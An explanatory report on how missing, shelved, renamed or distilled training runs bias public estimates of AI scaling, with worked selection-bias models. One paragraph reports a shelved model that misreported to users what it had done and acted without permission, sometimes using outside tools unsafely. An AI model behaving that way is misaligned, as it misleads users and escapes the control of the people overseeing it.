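# Abandoned, unreleased and renamed training runs, and how they distort public evidence on AI scaling

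## What the public can see of how AI models improve with scale

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to improve when developers train bigger versions on more text with more computing power. People outside the AI companies judge how much the models improve, and whether the gain still justifies the cost, mostly by comparing the models those companies release. But the companies have stopped some large training runs early, kept some finished models to themselves, and released others under a different name than people expected. These practices leave gaps and false labels in the public record, which can mislead anyone trying to estimate the effect of scale from the released models.

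### Training runs, compute and loss

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model on a planned amount of data and computing power, including any restarts from saved checkpoints. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which more than 100 independent experts reviewed the science.

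In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

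Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn the raw predictor into a usable assistant. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and be helpful to users, among other skills.

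Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gives each a probability of one in ten, and zero if it predicts perfectly. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. It depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

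Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a run uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study that the same Jared Kaplan co-led, give a rule of thumb for it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The leading companies seldom publish N or D for their flagship models, so outsiders usually have to estimate C.

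### Scaling laws and returns to scale

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that links loss to the resources spent. In its simplest form it is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute and A is a constant. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because ordinary text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls towards L∞ as compute grows.

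Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further 11% cut requires another tenfold increase in compute. They saw no sign of the curve bending at the top of their range, although they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. A floor can make the improvement much smaller, even with the same exponent. For a model with a loss of 2.5, ten times the compute brings the loss down to about 2.23 without a floor. If the floor is 1.5, only the 1.0 above it shrinks, and the loss falls to about 2.39.

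"Returns to scale" means how much a model improves for a given multiple of training compute, other things equal. For loss, this can be calculated from the formula once the floor and the exponent α have been estimated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls α the "return-to-scale exponent". It also warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so a scaling law is a local description of data, not a universal theorem. Under the formula, each further unit of compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so diminishing gains are expected even when the scaling law holds. Evidence that scaling had stopped working would have to be a loss clearly above the curve, which can't be identified without knowing the curve.

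The benefits of scale are harder to measure in test scores than in loss. A percentage score can stay near zero, rise quickly over a modest range of compute, and then level off near 100 because few questions remain to get right. The loss may fall smoothly throughout. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, notes that some researchers have reported abilities that appear only in much larger models, though others dispute this. It treats how well such abilities can be forecast from smaller runs as an open question.

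### Controlled studies and released models

The cleanest way to measure how models improve with scale is for one team to train many models of different sizes the same way and report them all. Kaplan and colleagues did roughly this. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all drawn from one collection of web pages. Most runs used the same number of training steps and the same batch size. For models above a billion parameters, they had to switch to a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) to save memory. Controlling the design let them test rival explanations for the improvement one at a time. For instance, a model with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower layers, so the network's shape could not explain much of the improvement with scale.

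Scaling results depend on the details of the experiment. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer who makes a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data. Two years later, a team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that data and model size should grow at roughly the same rate. Li and colleagues describe how later researchers reproduced both answers by changing a few details, including the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) and the choice of which parameters to count. If careful experimenters can reach different laws because of such details, comparisons of models from different companies and years are much less reliable.

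Controlled studies also use models far smaller than the ones under debate. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, of which only 13 reported training a model with more than two billion parameters. The largest had around seven billion, while Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law stays accurate beyond the data it was fitted to. AI companies have measurements of larger models, but Kaplan writes that "Labs rarely share this kind of data", partly for competitive reasons. Pachocki says OpenAI hesitated before publishing its loss figures because they show rivals where the company stands.

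For the largest models, the public has to rely on tests of whatever companies release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. For models without this kind of reasoning, the figure is 6 points a year. These rates are useful, but they measure progress over time and don't account for training compute. Calculating returns to scale from them would require knowing the compute behind each model and holding everything else fixed.

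Very little else stayed fixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that within the same few months, developers let models use more compute when answering, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and had models produce reasoning tokens. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, but someone who saw only the scores might credit it to a bigger pretraining run. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives figures in which GPT-4.5, an unusually large OpenAI model from February 2025, has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Someone comparing only those two scores might make the opposite mistake and conclude that size makes no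 difference.

The date of release matters too, since developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten. If the true factor is three, a model released two years after another could match it with a ninth of the compute, and an observer who attributed the newer model's quality to its size would be badly mistaken. Because the factor is so uncertain, observers can't correct for it with much confidence.

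OpenAI's loss record, published in November 2026, excludes the effects of post-training but still plots models by release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes it as covering 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Raschka welcomed the record but would still like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

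### Selection effects

Better data on recipes and dates would not solve the problem of which models appear in the comparison. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something connected with the outcome determines which cases we see. The standard example is the statistician Abraham Wald's study of damage to bombers that had returned from missions in the Second World War. In the usual telling, these bombers had many holes in the fuselage and few in the engines. Wald realised that the engines needed armour rather than the fuselage, because bombers hit in the engines had crashed and so were scarce in the sample.

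Companies decide whether to release a model after seeing how well it performs and what it would cost to run, both of which depend on the size and success of the training run. This selection can bias outsiders' estimates of how models improve with scale. If companies released finished models at random, those estimates would be noisier but, on average, no higher or lower. Published research has a milder version of the problem. A controlled study protects against selection only if researchers report every run, and just 17 of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues came with scores or checkpoints that a reader could check.

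Selection matters here because the models most relevant to the dispute over scaling often have the poorest public record. Since late 2024 people have argued over whether pretraining has hit a wall, meaning that larger runs no longer bring worthwhile gains. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) thought growing evidence pointed that way, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. In November 2026, Raschka took OpenAI's loss record as confirmation that pretraining had never plateaued. Both camps appeal to models that came late, changed their names or never shipped. Sceptics see a delayed or demoted flagship as a sign that the extra compute brought too little improvement. Others answer that the company botched the run, or that it had a good model and found it too expensive to offer. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, uses botched runs to explain the sharp fall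 in OpenAI's loss during 2026. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problems and got the delayed gains all at once. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, without claiming to know that it is true. gw cites an industry newsletter for the two years of failure, but no measured result from any of the runs.

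## The ways a training run can drop out of the public record

A missing run is a large training run whose result is absent from the public record or is described there misleadingly. The failed OpenAI runs in gw's account are examples, if they happened. For any missing run, outsiders may not know the model's test scores, its training compute, its name, or that the run took place.

Most of the public record starts with released models. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it checked recent releases from the leading companies, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. A model that its developer never released or announced is unlikely to appear in any of those places.

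### Six ways for a run to go missing

The table gives the usual position for each kind of missing run. Leaks and company statements sometimes fill in part of it.

| What happened to the run | Test scores | Training compute | Name | Fact that it took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before completion | No final scores exist | Missing | Missing unless leaked | Missing unless leaked |
| Completed and shelved | Missing | Missing | Sometimes public | Sometimes public |
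| Released under a lesser name | Public | Open to estimate | Misleading | Public |
| Replaced at release by a smaller model trained from it | Public for the smaller model only | Open to estimate for the smaller model only | Often missing | Often missing |
| Not yet released | Missing for now | Missing for now | Missing for now | Often missing for now |
| Never started because small tests discouraged it | None exist | None used | Usually none | No large run took place |

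A developer abandons a run when it stops training before using all the planned data and compute, and does not resume. OpenAI did this with a model codenamed Arrakis. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, October 2023) reported that engineers had begun work on it in late 2022 and that OpenAI had scrapped it by mid-2023. According to a summary by The Decoder, training started in the spring and the team soon found the model's performance insufficient. They spent a month trying to fix it before the leadership ended the project. Outsiders know this only because people familiar with the project talked to reporters, who published no score or compute figure. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Arrakis was meant to be efficient, so that OpenAI could run ChatGPT more cheaply. Even a full account of the failure might therefore reveal more about that design than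 about the value of larger runs.

A shelved model is one that its developer finished training and then decided not to release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The public therefore knows the model's name and a reason it was not released, but has no scores to compare with its compute. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) includes OpenAI's description of "the Astra model" as state-of-the-art in several fields, but this appears to refer to the earlier GPT-6 Astra, since it closely matches the company's launch text for that model.

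The version numbers are not much help either. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) compared it with "its predecessor GPT-6 Astra", which might alert a careful reader to the gap in the numbering. But in October OpenAI had published a safety report for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, titled *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), so anyone checking the sequence would find a 6.1 and might conclude that nothing was missing. A new number also doesn't prove that there was a new pretraining run, because a developer can produce a new version by giving an existing model more post-training.

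A developer may train a model as its next flagship, then release it under a name that suggests a smaller step. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Such a model's scores are public, but people who follow only the main version numbers will overlook the run or misjudge its size.

Sometimes a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and releases only the smaller one. Outsiders can test the smaller model and estimate its training compute, but they may never learn that the larger run existed. The released model may look surprisingly good for its size.

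A model counts as not yet released if training has finished and the developer still intends to release it. Epoch AI estimates that the training of GPT-4.5 probably ended in September 2024, about five months before its release. OpenAI's loss record of November 2026 includes an unnamed internal model, so the public has a loss figure for that model before its release. Cotra and Denain mark it with a hollow square and leave it out of their trend line. Unreleased models usually become public later, but on any given date they include some of the newest runs, which are often the largest. The developer can also later decide not to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

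A planned run that never started is a borderline case for this list. Before committing to a large run, developers carry out smaller experiments, often called derisking runs, and a bad result can end the plan. These decisions still affect the evidence, because they determine which large runs anyone attempts. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a statistical analysis of 92 openly available models, describes designs that nobody trained or reported as "inherently unobservable". A shelved model's score could leak, but there is no score for a model that nobody trained. Small tests can also miss problems that appear at larger scale. The Decoder reports that Arrakis's sparse design, in which only part of the network works on each input, did well in early tests but failed in the larger model.

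### Experiments, delays and withdrawals

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work that never becomes a product, but most of that work does not count as a missing run in this report. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the final runs behind released models with each company's total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. Over slightly later periods, they accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

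The remainder covers small experiments, generating synthetic training data, and unreleased models, which the published figures do not separate. At OpenAI it came to about $4.5 billion, some nine times the cost of all the final runs. That could have paid for several abandoned flagship models, or for thousands of experiments and no abandoned flagships, so it is only a very loose upper limit on what OpenAI spent on missing runs that year. Denain and Wu also warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the remainder probably accounts for a smaller share of the actual operations than of the dollars spent.

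An experiment counts as a missing run only if it is large enough to matter to claims about scaling. A workable test is whether it used training compute comparable to that of the developer's best released model at the time. This threshold is a convention, and a different one would change the number of missing runs.

A product's late release does not by itself show that a training run is missing, because the expected date was for the product, not for a particular run. Epoch AI notes that many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. Some runs could have failed during that time, or OpenAI may not have started the relevant training until long after people expected the release.

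Taking a model offline after release does less damage to the public record. Outsiders can no longer run new tests on it, but its published scores, name and date remain. It counts as a missing run only if the company withdrew it before anyone had measured it.

### Hard cases

Large training runs take months, and developers often return to a saved checkpoint after a hardware fault or unstable training. If they then continue towards the same planned model, this is still one run, even if they replace some bad data. If they finish the planned training and later train further from the final checkpoint on a newly planned amount of data, the continuation is better treated as a second run, whose total compute includes that of the first.

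The compute figure should cover only the training that contributed to the final parameters. Suppose a developer trains on 6 trillion tokens, goes back to the checkpoint at 4 trillion, and then trains on 8 trillion new ones. The finished model has had 12 trillion tokens of training, although the developer trained on 14 trillion in total. The discarded training is not a separate missing run, but when it makes up most of the original run, the public record of a released model can omit something very close to an abandoned run.

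A flagship that disappoints as a product can still be useful as a teacher for a smaller model. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the teacher's. The answer depends on what the figure is for. The rule C ≈ 6ND covers the operations used to train a model's own parameters, so someone using the figure to fit a scaling law should leave the teacher out and record the distillation as a difference in method. Someone estimating the smaller model's development cost should include at least part of the teacher's cost. In either case the teacher is a missing run, and it belongs with the models replaced at release because the public sees its influence only through the smaller model.

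Restricted access is harder to classify, because companies restrict models to different degrees. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), offered the model to a limited set of organisations at first and promised it to paying users within days. It also gave test results, including 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. This was a staged release, so the run is not missing from the public record. However, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would remain with a small group of trusted testers, so outsiders can check most of its scores but not those that depend on the restricted capabilities.

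Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened the launch to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. If a model stays with selected customers indefinitely, the public has its name and whatever scores the developer chooses to publish, but few independent scores. Such a run is best described as partly missing, with a list of what is absent. Denain and Wu exclude models sold privately to customers from their count of final runs. They expect this to make little difference because such models are probably public ones with a small amount of extra training.

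Conversely, one base model (the product of pretraining) can appear under several names. In its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI presumed that o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the December preview of o3 were all built on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. It estimated that the extra training used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. If that is right, counting each name as a new pretraining run would greatly overstate the number of runs. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss record shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. This would look like repeated failures of scaling if each product in that period came from a new large run, but it is much weaker evidence if many of them shared a few bases. Similar losses do not establish which models shared a base, so counting the runs requires information from the developer.

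### Why companies hold models back

The simplest reason not to release a model is that it did not perform well enough, which is why OpenAI gave up on Arrakis. But companies also have reasons to hold back a good model.

A developer may not release a trained model because it would cost too much to serve to users. A conventional model with ten times the parameters needs roughly ten times the computation for every token it generates, and customers may not be willing to pay that much more for the improvement. Epoch AI suggests that reducing these costs may have influenced OpenAI's choice of a smaller model for GPT-5, but is unsure how much, because OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a smaller one.

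A developer can also have too few chips to post-train a model it has already pretrained. Post-training takes experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had too little time and computing power to apply its new reasoning methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5. A company in that position might leave a sound base model unused while it improves a smaller one.

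Safety was the stated reason in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff also reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks unaided.

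Secrecy is another motive for not releasing a model. Pachocki worried that loss figures would show rivals where OpenAI stands, and releasing a model reveals more than those figures do. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A developer with a large lead might prefer to use its best model internally, where competitors cannot copy it.

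These motives can operate together, and outsiders usually hear of at most one, so events that look the same from outside can have opposite causes. Neither Arrakis nor GPT-6.1 Astra reached the public, Arrakis because it performed too poorly and GPT-6.1 Astra despite being more capable than its predecessors. When a small model appears in place of an expected large one, the large run may have failed, or it may have produced an excellent teacher for the small model.

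Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* took the non-appearance of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus and OpenAI's Orion, the codename of what became GPT-4.5, as a strong sign that neither model performed especially well. That inference holds only if companies seldom hold back good models. Safety concerns were an unlikely reason to hold back a model at that time, since even in 2026 Zeff called the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. High serving costs and chip shortages were much more common problems, and either could have kept a strong model off the market.

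## Whether missing runs make returns to scale look better or worse

Public evidence makes returns to scale look better than they are when developers discard weak large models, and worse when they keep strong ones private. The size of the error, and sometimes its direction, also depends on which smaller models are missing and on what an outsider wants to know.

### Average gain, best result and chance of success

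People who ask whether scaling still works may want to know how much better larger runs do on average, how good a model can get with a given amount of training compute, or how likely a large run is to succeed. If a developer trains ten large models and releases only the best three, the public will overestimate the average result, judge the best result correctly, and not know that the other seven runs fell short.

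Most estimates of returns to scale from released models measure the average gain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for release period and developer, they found that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. The average gain may be different across all the models that developers trained, including those they didn't release.

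Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated something closer to the best result by fitting a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 model checkpoints. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives about 56% on MMLU-Pro. Discarded weak models hardly affect an estimate like this, but missing strong ones do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit could be higher than their curve if an under-represented type of model consistently does better for its compute.

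A list of released models can't give the chance of success, because it leaves out the failures. The average gain from scale doesn't give that chance either, because runs of the same size vary. If larger runs scored 10 points higher on average than runs with a tenth of the compute, and scores at each size had a standard deviation of 5 points, a single larger run would still score below a single smaller one about 8% of the time.

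### How a release bar changes the apparent gain

Developers are more likely to release a new model when it does well, as Liu and colleagues note. A simple model shows what this does to the apparent returns to scale. It is a worked example with invented numbers, not a finding from data. Each finished run gets a score:

score = a + b·x + ε

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by one when compute rises tenfold. The true average gain from a tenfold increase in compute is b points, and a sets the starting level. The noise term, ε, covers everything that makes one run turn out better or worse than others of its size. It follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

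The developer releases a model only if its score is above a bar, which rises by k points for each tenfold increase in compute. Let α be the distance from the expected score up to the bar, in units of σ:

α = (bar − (a + b·x)) / σ

If the bar is below the expected score, α is negative. The share of runs that clear the bar is 1 − Φ(α), where Φ(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable (one with mean zero and standard deviation one) falls below α. These runs had better luck than average. Their noise terms average σλ, where

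λ = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

and φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α. The average released score is therefore a + b·x + σλ. Since λ is always positive, a release bar makes models of every size look better than they are on average.

The bar's effect on the slope is less obvious. As x increases, the expected score rises at rate b and the bar at rate k, so α changes at rate (k − b)/σ. For each unit of α, λ changes at a rate of λ(λ − α), which we can call δ. Adding the change in average luck to the true gain gives the slope that an outsider sees at that point:

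observed slope = b + σ·δ·(k − b)/σ = (1 − δ)b + δk

Because δ always lies between zero and one, the observed slope is a weighted average of the true gain and the rise in the bar, with δ as the weight on the latter. The more runs the bar removes, the more closely the released models' scores track the bar. The weight δ is 0.11 when the bar is two standard deviations below the expected score, 0.64 when the bar equals the expected score, and 0.89 when it is two standard deviations above.

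For example, suppose b is 10 points, σ is 5, and the expected score and the bar are both 50 for smaller runs. Half of the smaller runs then clear the bar, with an average score of 54.0. Runs with ten times the compute have an expected score of 60, and the table shows what happens to them under three different bars.

| Rise in the bar per tenfold compute (k) | Bar for the larger runs | Share of larger runs released | Average score of those released | Apparent gain (true gain: 10) |
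|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 98% | 60.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 64.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 70 | 2% | 71.9 | 17.9 |

With the flat bar, nearly all the larger runs reach the public, but only the better half of the smaller runs do. This makes the smaller models look better than they are, so the gain from scale looks too small. When the bar rises as fast as the expected score, the released averages are 4 points too high at both sizes, so the measured gain is correct. With the steepest bar, only the luckiest 2% of larger runs are released, and the gain looks almost twice as large as it is. A release bar therefore always makes average scores look too high, but the slope looks too steep if the bar rises faster than the expected score (k > b) and too shallow if it rises more slowly (k < b).

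The same bars distort estimates of the best result less. In this example, the true 98th percentile also rises by 10 points, but among released models it would rise by 8.7 points with the flat bar and 15.0 points with the steepest.

Real bars could be of either kind. A research group that publishes any model able to beat a fixed baseline has a flat bar. A company selling access to its models has reason to set a steeper one, because larger models cost more to serve. Competition also raises the bar over time. If the bar rises by 8 points a year and a company takes two years to increase its training compute tenfold, k is 16. But methods also improve over those two years, which raises the expected score of a new run. Missing runs therefore exaggerate the slope only if the bar rises faster than better methods and more compute together raise expected scores.

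The steepest bar in the table could not last, because only about one large run in 44 clears it, and no company could afford to train 44 flagships for each one it sold. Such a bar would produce long periods without large releases, but so could other causes, such as a chip shortage.

The noise in the example is roughly in line with the variation among real models. Mertens and colleagues found that, after their adjustments, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If that variation follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.63 of a tenfold step in compute, compared with 0.5 in the example. Raising σ to match would reduce the apparent gain under the flat bar from 6.3 to 5.7 points. The real figure for luck could be lower, because some of the 41-fold range reflects deliberate choices such as specialising in a subject. It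 could also be higher, because the study has no data on the runs that developers discarded, many of which were probably at the bottom of the range.

A release bar alone can't explain all of the data. If the true relationship is a straight line, a release bar leaves the averages for released models on a line that is straight or gets steeper as compute grows. Mertens and colleagues found the reverse among major developers, with ten times the compute adding 1.10 to the log-odds for models below the median compute but only 0.47 for those above it. This may reflect real diminishing returns on this test or the absence of strong large models. It may also reflect poor compute figures, since the study relied on an outside website's estimates for many of the large proprietary models, and random errors in compute make a fitted slope shallower.

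All these calculations describe averages over many runs, but few runs exist at the largest sizes. With four models at each size and no filtering, chance would give the measured gain a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the bias from the flat bar. Small samples also affect estimates of how training compute has grown. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) had 123 milestone systems but only 16 in their main estimate for large-scale models. They warned that the apparently slower growth in compute among those models might be noise.

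### Several attempts behind one release

A developer may also train several models and release the best. With four independent attempts, the best score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5 points in the example. If a developer made one attempt at the smaller size and four at the larger, outsiders would see a gain of about 15 points instead of 10. They might attribute the whole gain to scale, though about a third came from picking the best of four attempts.

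Getting the extra 5 points takes four attempts, which use four times the compute of one. In this example, using that much compute for a single run would add 6 points on average. An outsider who knew about all four attempts could count their compute, but the usual estimate covers only the run that produced the released model.

The bias reverses if developers make more attempts at the smaller size. This is plausible because small runs cost less, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that repeated experimentation may be easier at small scale. With four small attempts and one large one, the apparent gain falls to about 5 points. If developers make the same number of attempts at both sizes, the reported performance level is too high but the slope is right.

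There is direct evidence of selection among variants of a model, though not among full pretraining runs. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck alone could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

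When a developer picks the best of several similar runs, retesting the chosen model removes any advantage that came from luck in testing, but not one that came from luck in training, because then the model really is better than the others. Still, the next run of the same size will probably not match it, so its score is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from a given amount of compute.

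Attempts by one team also tend to resemble each other, because they share data, code and people. If the correlation between four attempts is 0.5, the advantage of the best one in the example shrinks from about 5 points to 3.6. Yang and Chen (2026) studied luck in testing in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* and calculated that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The right number is hard to determine even with full access to the variants. For one set of closely related models, the correlation between overall scores was 0.46 when they resampled individual test questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects on one of the tests. Outsiders usually don't know the correlation or the number of attempts.

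### Runs that small tests rule out

Developers also select recipes before a large run begins, using derisking experiments. If only the recipes that do well in these experiments are used in large runs, large models will have better recipes than small ones on average. A comparison of the two will then overstate the benefit of scale, because some of the improvement comes from the recipe.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the size of this error for the amount of training data. In a simplified version of the scaling law, loss is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens and β measures how quickly more data reduces the loss. Each developer's methods also have some quality that outsiders can't observe, which makes its data go further. With enough models, the estimate of β comes out at

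β × (1 + c/v)

Here c is the covariance between the logarithm of D and the hidden quality, and v is how much the logarithm of D varies among models after removing its general growth over time. If developers with better methods use more data, c is positive, which makes the returns to data look too high and the rate of algorithmic progress look too low.

Whitfill notes that c could also be negative. A company with much better methods may beat its rivals with a modest run, and so have no reason to pay for a larger one. In his simulations, true algorithmic progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to assume.

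One comparison suggests a negative c. An earlier statistical study of published language models put β at around 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. But for selection to explain the whole gap, c/v would have to be about −0.89, meaning that developers who used ten times as much data as others at the same date used it almost eight times less efficiently. That seems too large, so other causes probably account for much of the gap. Whitfill himself calls the comparison a first pass, and the earlier study attributed the gap to the size of the models in its dataset.

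### Teachers that nobody counts

Distillation can make a released model seem to have needed less compute than it did. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a large teacher, uses it to train a student with another 10²⁵ FLOP, and releases only the student. An outsider who correctly estimates the student's own compute will count 10²⁵ FLOP, although producing it took six times as much. On a chart of scores against the logarithm of compute, the student will appear log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.78 of a tenfold step too far to the left. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the student performs as well as an ordinary model trained with all 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it will score 7.8 points higher than expected. Someone who didn't know about the teacher would probably attribute those points to better algorithms.

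That figure is close to an upper limit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that distillation takes more compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss when the teacher's pretraining is included. An ordinary run could therefore match the student with less than the full 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Distillation often looks more efficient when the teacher's pretraining is left out.

Uncounted teachers can also make returns to scale look worse. In the example, an ordinary model scores 50 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 60 at 10²⁶. If the public sees the distilled student in place of the smaller ordinary model, the scores are 57.8 and 60, and ten times the compute seems to add only 2.2 points. The slope would be right if the larger model had also learned from a teacher, in the same proportion, but both models would then seem unusually efficient next to older models trained without a teacher.

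Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how large the effect can be. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a model from 15.6 billion parameters to 4.2 billion and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, using the original model as the teacher. By the 6ND rule, the retraining took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the teacher on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300 times as much.

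Minitron is the end point of one of the trends that Mertens and colleagues report, a 50-fold fall in the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. They count only the 10^21.4 FLOP used to retrain Minitron, and compare it with the 10^23.1 used for an earlier Google model. If the teacher's compute is added, the 50-fold fall becomes a sixfold rise. Counting all of the teacher's compute is harsh, because Nvidia also used the teacher to make an 8-billion-parameter model and could release the teacher itself. But even a third of it is about twice what the Google model used. Mertens and colleagues do list teacher models among the things that can make a developer more efficient, so leaving out the teacher's compute is not a mistake, but it means that their figure doesn't measure how much compute a developer would need to reach that score from scratch.

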